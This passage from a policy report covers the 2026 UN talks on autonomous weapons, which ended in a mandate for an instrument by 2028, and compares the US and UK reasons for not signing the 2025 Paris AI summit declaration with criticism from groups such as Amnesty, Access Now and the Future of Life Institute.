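The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The expert group finished its work in September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the group's final text a sufficient foundation for starting negotiations, even though it did not reflect all the progress made. The next step was for the convention's review conference in November to adopt a mandate.

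Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch warned on 12 November, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) quotes an Amnesty programme director who said autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening negotiations.

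They did not succeed. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports from Geneva that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November, states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left its legal status open, so it could still become a binding protocol. The states have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

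The consensus rule makes another blocked decision in 2028 quite likely. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Bruun and colleagues note that discussions had already expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and if they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind three of the states most able to build them.

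## How the criticism compares with the US and UK refusals to sign

A state can stay out of an agreement because it asks too much or too little. The United States does not seem to have given a reason for declining to sign the Paris declaration, and the United Kingdom gave several that don't quite fit together. The Law Gazette nevertheless thought the two had declined "apparently for contrary reasons", and an opinion column in the Deccan Herald also took the British reason to be the opposite of the American one. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that several other countries involved in the Bletchley Park process also refused to sign.

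### Vance's speech and the American silence

Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, told the summit on 11 February that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The speech makes four points:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", and other countries should choose the US as their partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off.
- AI must be free from ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool for censorship.
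- AI should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance directed the argument about regulation mainly at Europe. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act makes companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the cost of complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, leads some firms to block European users. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He still wanted international rules, but ones that foster AI rather than strangle it.

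JD Vance's best argument is that the companies asking for safety rules often already dominate the market, so governments should check whether a rule protects the public or the company. That check is sensible, but the argument supports rules that cost small firms less to follow, or action against monopolies, at least as well as it supports having few rules.

Vance's four points do not explain why the United States refused to sign. None of them refers to the declaration, which is non-binding and would not have obliged the country to regulate anything. His points and the declaration even agree in places. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, academics at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, point out in *Expert Comment* that the declaration's priorities include avoiding market concentration and using AI in ways that benefit workers.

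Reuters reported the same day that the US did not immediately explain its decision not to sign, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* also reported finding no official statement. According to RUSI, many people suspected that the wording on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that the refusal was unsurprising because the administration's "version of free speech blacklists these terms".

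The guess is plausible. The declaration's title includes the word "inclusive," and Vance mocked image generators in his speech for depicting George Washington as black. The title also includes "sustainable," and Vance wanted power plants built quickly. China's signature may also have mattered, since he warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes is never worthwhile. But nobody in the administration seems to have confirmed any of these explanations.

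### The British reasons

The same day, a British government spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and not enough on "harder questions around national security". Lord Vallance (2025) repeated this almost word for word two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, as did Baroness Twycross (2025) in a letter that July.

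Other British statements suggest that the UK also disliked something that was in the text. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with". A government source quoted by PYMNTS was concerned about specific language that the UK could not amend. In March, Clark (2025) explained in another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the UK had worked for wording that balanced "opportunity with security" but could not reach agreement on every part. Vance had also used the word "opportunity", so the UK may have wanted a text that was friendlier to industry as well as firmer on security.

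Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the UK government disagreed with, and it still is, although ministers have had chances to explain. In April 2025 Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. Vallance offered to write to her with the "precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025). Twycross's letter, which answered a similar question from a different peer three months later, does not identify any wording.

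Downing Street insisted that the decision "isn't about the US", and the next morning a minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain had simply followed Washington, as LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025) reports. The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives" in its national interest. This doesn't rule out US influence, because staying on good terms with Washington is also a national interest. UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

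Tasioulas and colleagues believe that Britain was aligning itself with the US and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. They give no direct evidence for this, but the government would probably have denied following the US whether or not it had.

### The texts that Britain did sign

Ministers have given different lists of the other summit agreements that Britain signed. The spokesperson on 11 February and Twycross in July mentioned two, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Clark also mentioned a third, on AI's impact on the workforce, but did not name the document.

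The first two agreements are easier to trace. The sustainability agreement is presumably the French-led environmental coalition, since *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025), from Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, lists the UK as a participant. The cybersecurity agreement is probably *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), a risk analysis from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed.

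The government's support for the coalition is hard to reconcile with its complaint that the declaration lacked clarity. Access Now criticised the coalition as a "non-binding instrument without financial commitment". If vagueness alone had put the government off the declaration, it should have stayed out of the coalition too. The best defence is that a declaration by leaders on how the world should govern AI matters more than a research partnership, so a government can reasonably hold the declaration to a stricter standard.

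The UK government's complaint about national security is partly about the declaration's scope, since a footnote limits it to civil uses and so excludes military AI. But the government had a point about threats such as cyberattacks, which criminals can carry out with civil AI. The declaration offers little on these beyond the general wish that AI should be "safe" and "secure".

### What other organisations thought

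People worried about the most advanced AI also found the text too weak. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called on countries not to sign it because it was vague and unambitious. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that "this weakness led countries not to sign". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

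Tegmark's explanation fits the reasons Britain gave publicly. It is hard to believe for the United States, whose vice-president had told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Stronger safety commitments would more likely have discouraged the United States from signing.

UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the declaration before its release as "not strong enough" and said the summit's agenda lacked the safety commitments of earlier meetings. The institute also criticised a few large companies for charging "extortionate" rent for access to AI.

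Access Now focused on human rights. It credited the declaration with "the right intentions" but found it "devoid of tangible action", and said the summit fell short of what the UN General Assembly had already agreed. It reads several Assembly resolutions as prohibiting AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. General Assembly resolutions don't generally bind states either, but these describe something states should not do, which the declaration does not.

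ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* (2025) calls the declaration's language on human rights "weak and generic". The organisation also complained that the summit focused on private companies' AI and neglected the use of AI in welfare, migration and policing.

ARTICLE 19 and Vance both care about free speech but disagree about regulation. Vance fears that governments will make companies remove opinions that officials dislike. ARTICLE 19 fears a "race to the bottom" in which states drop safeguards to attract investment. Both fears can be justified, because "regulation" covers very different laws. A state could refuse to police misinformation and still require a welfare agency to explain why its software rejected someone. Vance's objection to the Digital Services Act is therefore a poor argument against requirements like the one for welfare agencies.

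Some organisations were more positive. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the declaration's move away from existential threats and towards sustainability, human rights and work, but thought the summit had missed an opportunity because the leading democracies could not agree on a common approach. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, found the text "high level" but saw the number of governments behind it as a positive signal. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, were glad that AI's environmental impact had reached international politics.

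Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the British government for not signing. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), the charity's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, warned that the refusal put Britain's reputation as a leader on trustworthy AI at risk. He wanted bolder government action against AI-generated misinformation and objected to leaving the decisions to technology companies. Signing would not have required such action, but it would have given Full Fact a commitment to cite when lobbying ministers.

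Criticising the declaration was therefore different from wanting governments to reject it:

| Who | Main concern | Position on signing |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Vance) | Excessive regulation | Did not sign and gave no reason |
| United Kingdom (Twycross) | Unclear on governance, too little on national security | Did not sign |
| Future of Life Institute (CSIS) | Vague and unambitious | Urged countries not to sign |
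| Access Now | No action behind the stated intentions | Did not say |
| ARTICLE 19 | Weak human rights language | Did not say |
| Full Fact | Too little action on AI misinformation | Criticised the UK for not signing |
| Amnesty International | Neglect of human rights at the summit | Did not say |
| Human Rights Watch | No known statement on the declaration | Did not say |

### Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the refusals

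Amnesty criticised Vance's call for deregulation but did not discuss either refusal in its statements on the summit. Human Rights Watch did not mention Vance, but its argument for enforceable law, which it made about Google, conflicts with his position just as clearly. Neither organisation told governments whether to sign.

The sharpest disagreement between Amnesty and Vance is about what large technology companies want. Vance said they ask for regulation to keep out competitors, whereas Satija said they try to stifle regulation by presenting it as the enemy of innovation. Both may be right, but about different rules. A dominant company can profit from a licensing requirement that smaller rivals cannot afford, but it has no such reason to welcome a ban on one of its products or a law that lets injured people sue. Amnesty asked for the second kind of rule, so Vance's suspicion of companies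 that lobby for regulation largely doesn't apply to its proposals.

Vance and Amnesty are both concerned about surveillance. Vance condemned "hostile foreign adversaries" that use AI to watch people and censor speech, and promised to block them. Amnesty objects to mass surveillance by any government, including democracies such as India. Vance's four points don't address elected governments' surveillance of their own people.

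Britain's position is harder to compare with Amnesty's because the two complaints sound alike. The government wanted more "practical clarity", and Amnesty wanted rules specific enough for people to rely on. Access Now's remark about the lack of tangible action is even closer to Britain's complaint. The drafters could have partly satisfied all three by naming a body to carry out the declaration's promises and setting it a deadline.

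The similarity doesn't go much further. Britain wanted clarity about how countries should govern AI together, while Amnesty wanted individuals to be able to obtain an explanation and a remedy. A sentence banning police use of facial recognition would have made the declaration much clearer, but nothing in the British statements suggests the government would have welcomed it. Ministers also did not criticise the human rights passages as too weak. Twycross's letter describes legislation that would encourage innovation and "minimise burden on businesses", and does not mention human rights.

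Amnesty and Britain could well be opponents on security. Amnesty wanted rules that also restrain police, border agencies and national security bodies. Britain wanted the declaration to address the threat AI poses to national security, and governments often respond to such threats by giving those same bodies more power. It isn't clear from the statements what Britain had in mind, so this disagreement is only a possibility. But it would be a mistake to count Britain's refusal to sign as support for the human rights critics.

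### The worth of a signature

Signing did not make a government stricter about AI. The EU signed the declaration and, at about the same time, abandoned its planned rules on AI liability. Tasioulas and colleagues note that American businesses had criticised those rules, and they see a "Trump factor" pulling Europe towards lighter regulation. Britain refused to sign, yet Twycross wrote five months later that it still intended to bring forward AI legislation, an intention no vaguer than what the signatories promised in Paris.

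The United States and Britain both signed the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI in September 2024. They also reportedly endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which is as voluntary as the Paris one. If the reports are right, Britain probably did not refuse to sign in Paris because the declaration lacked binding commitments, and the United States was not opposed to every joint statement on AI.
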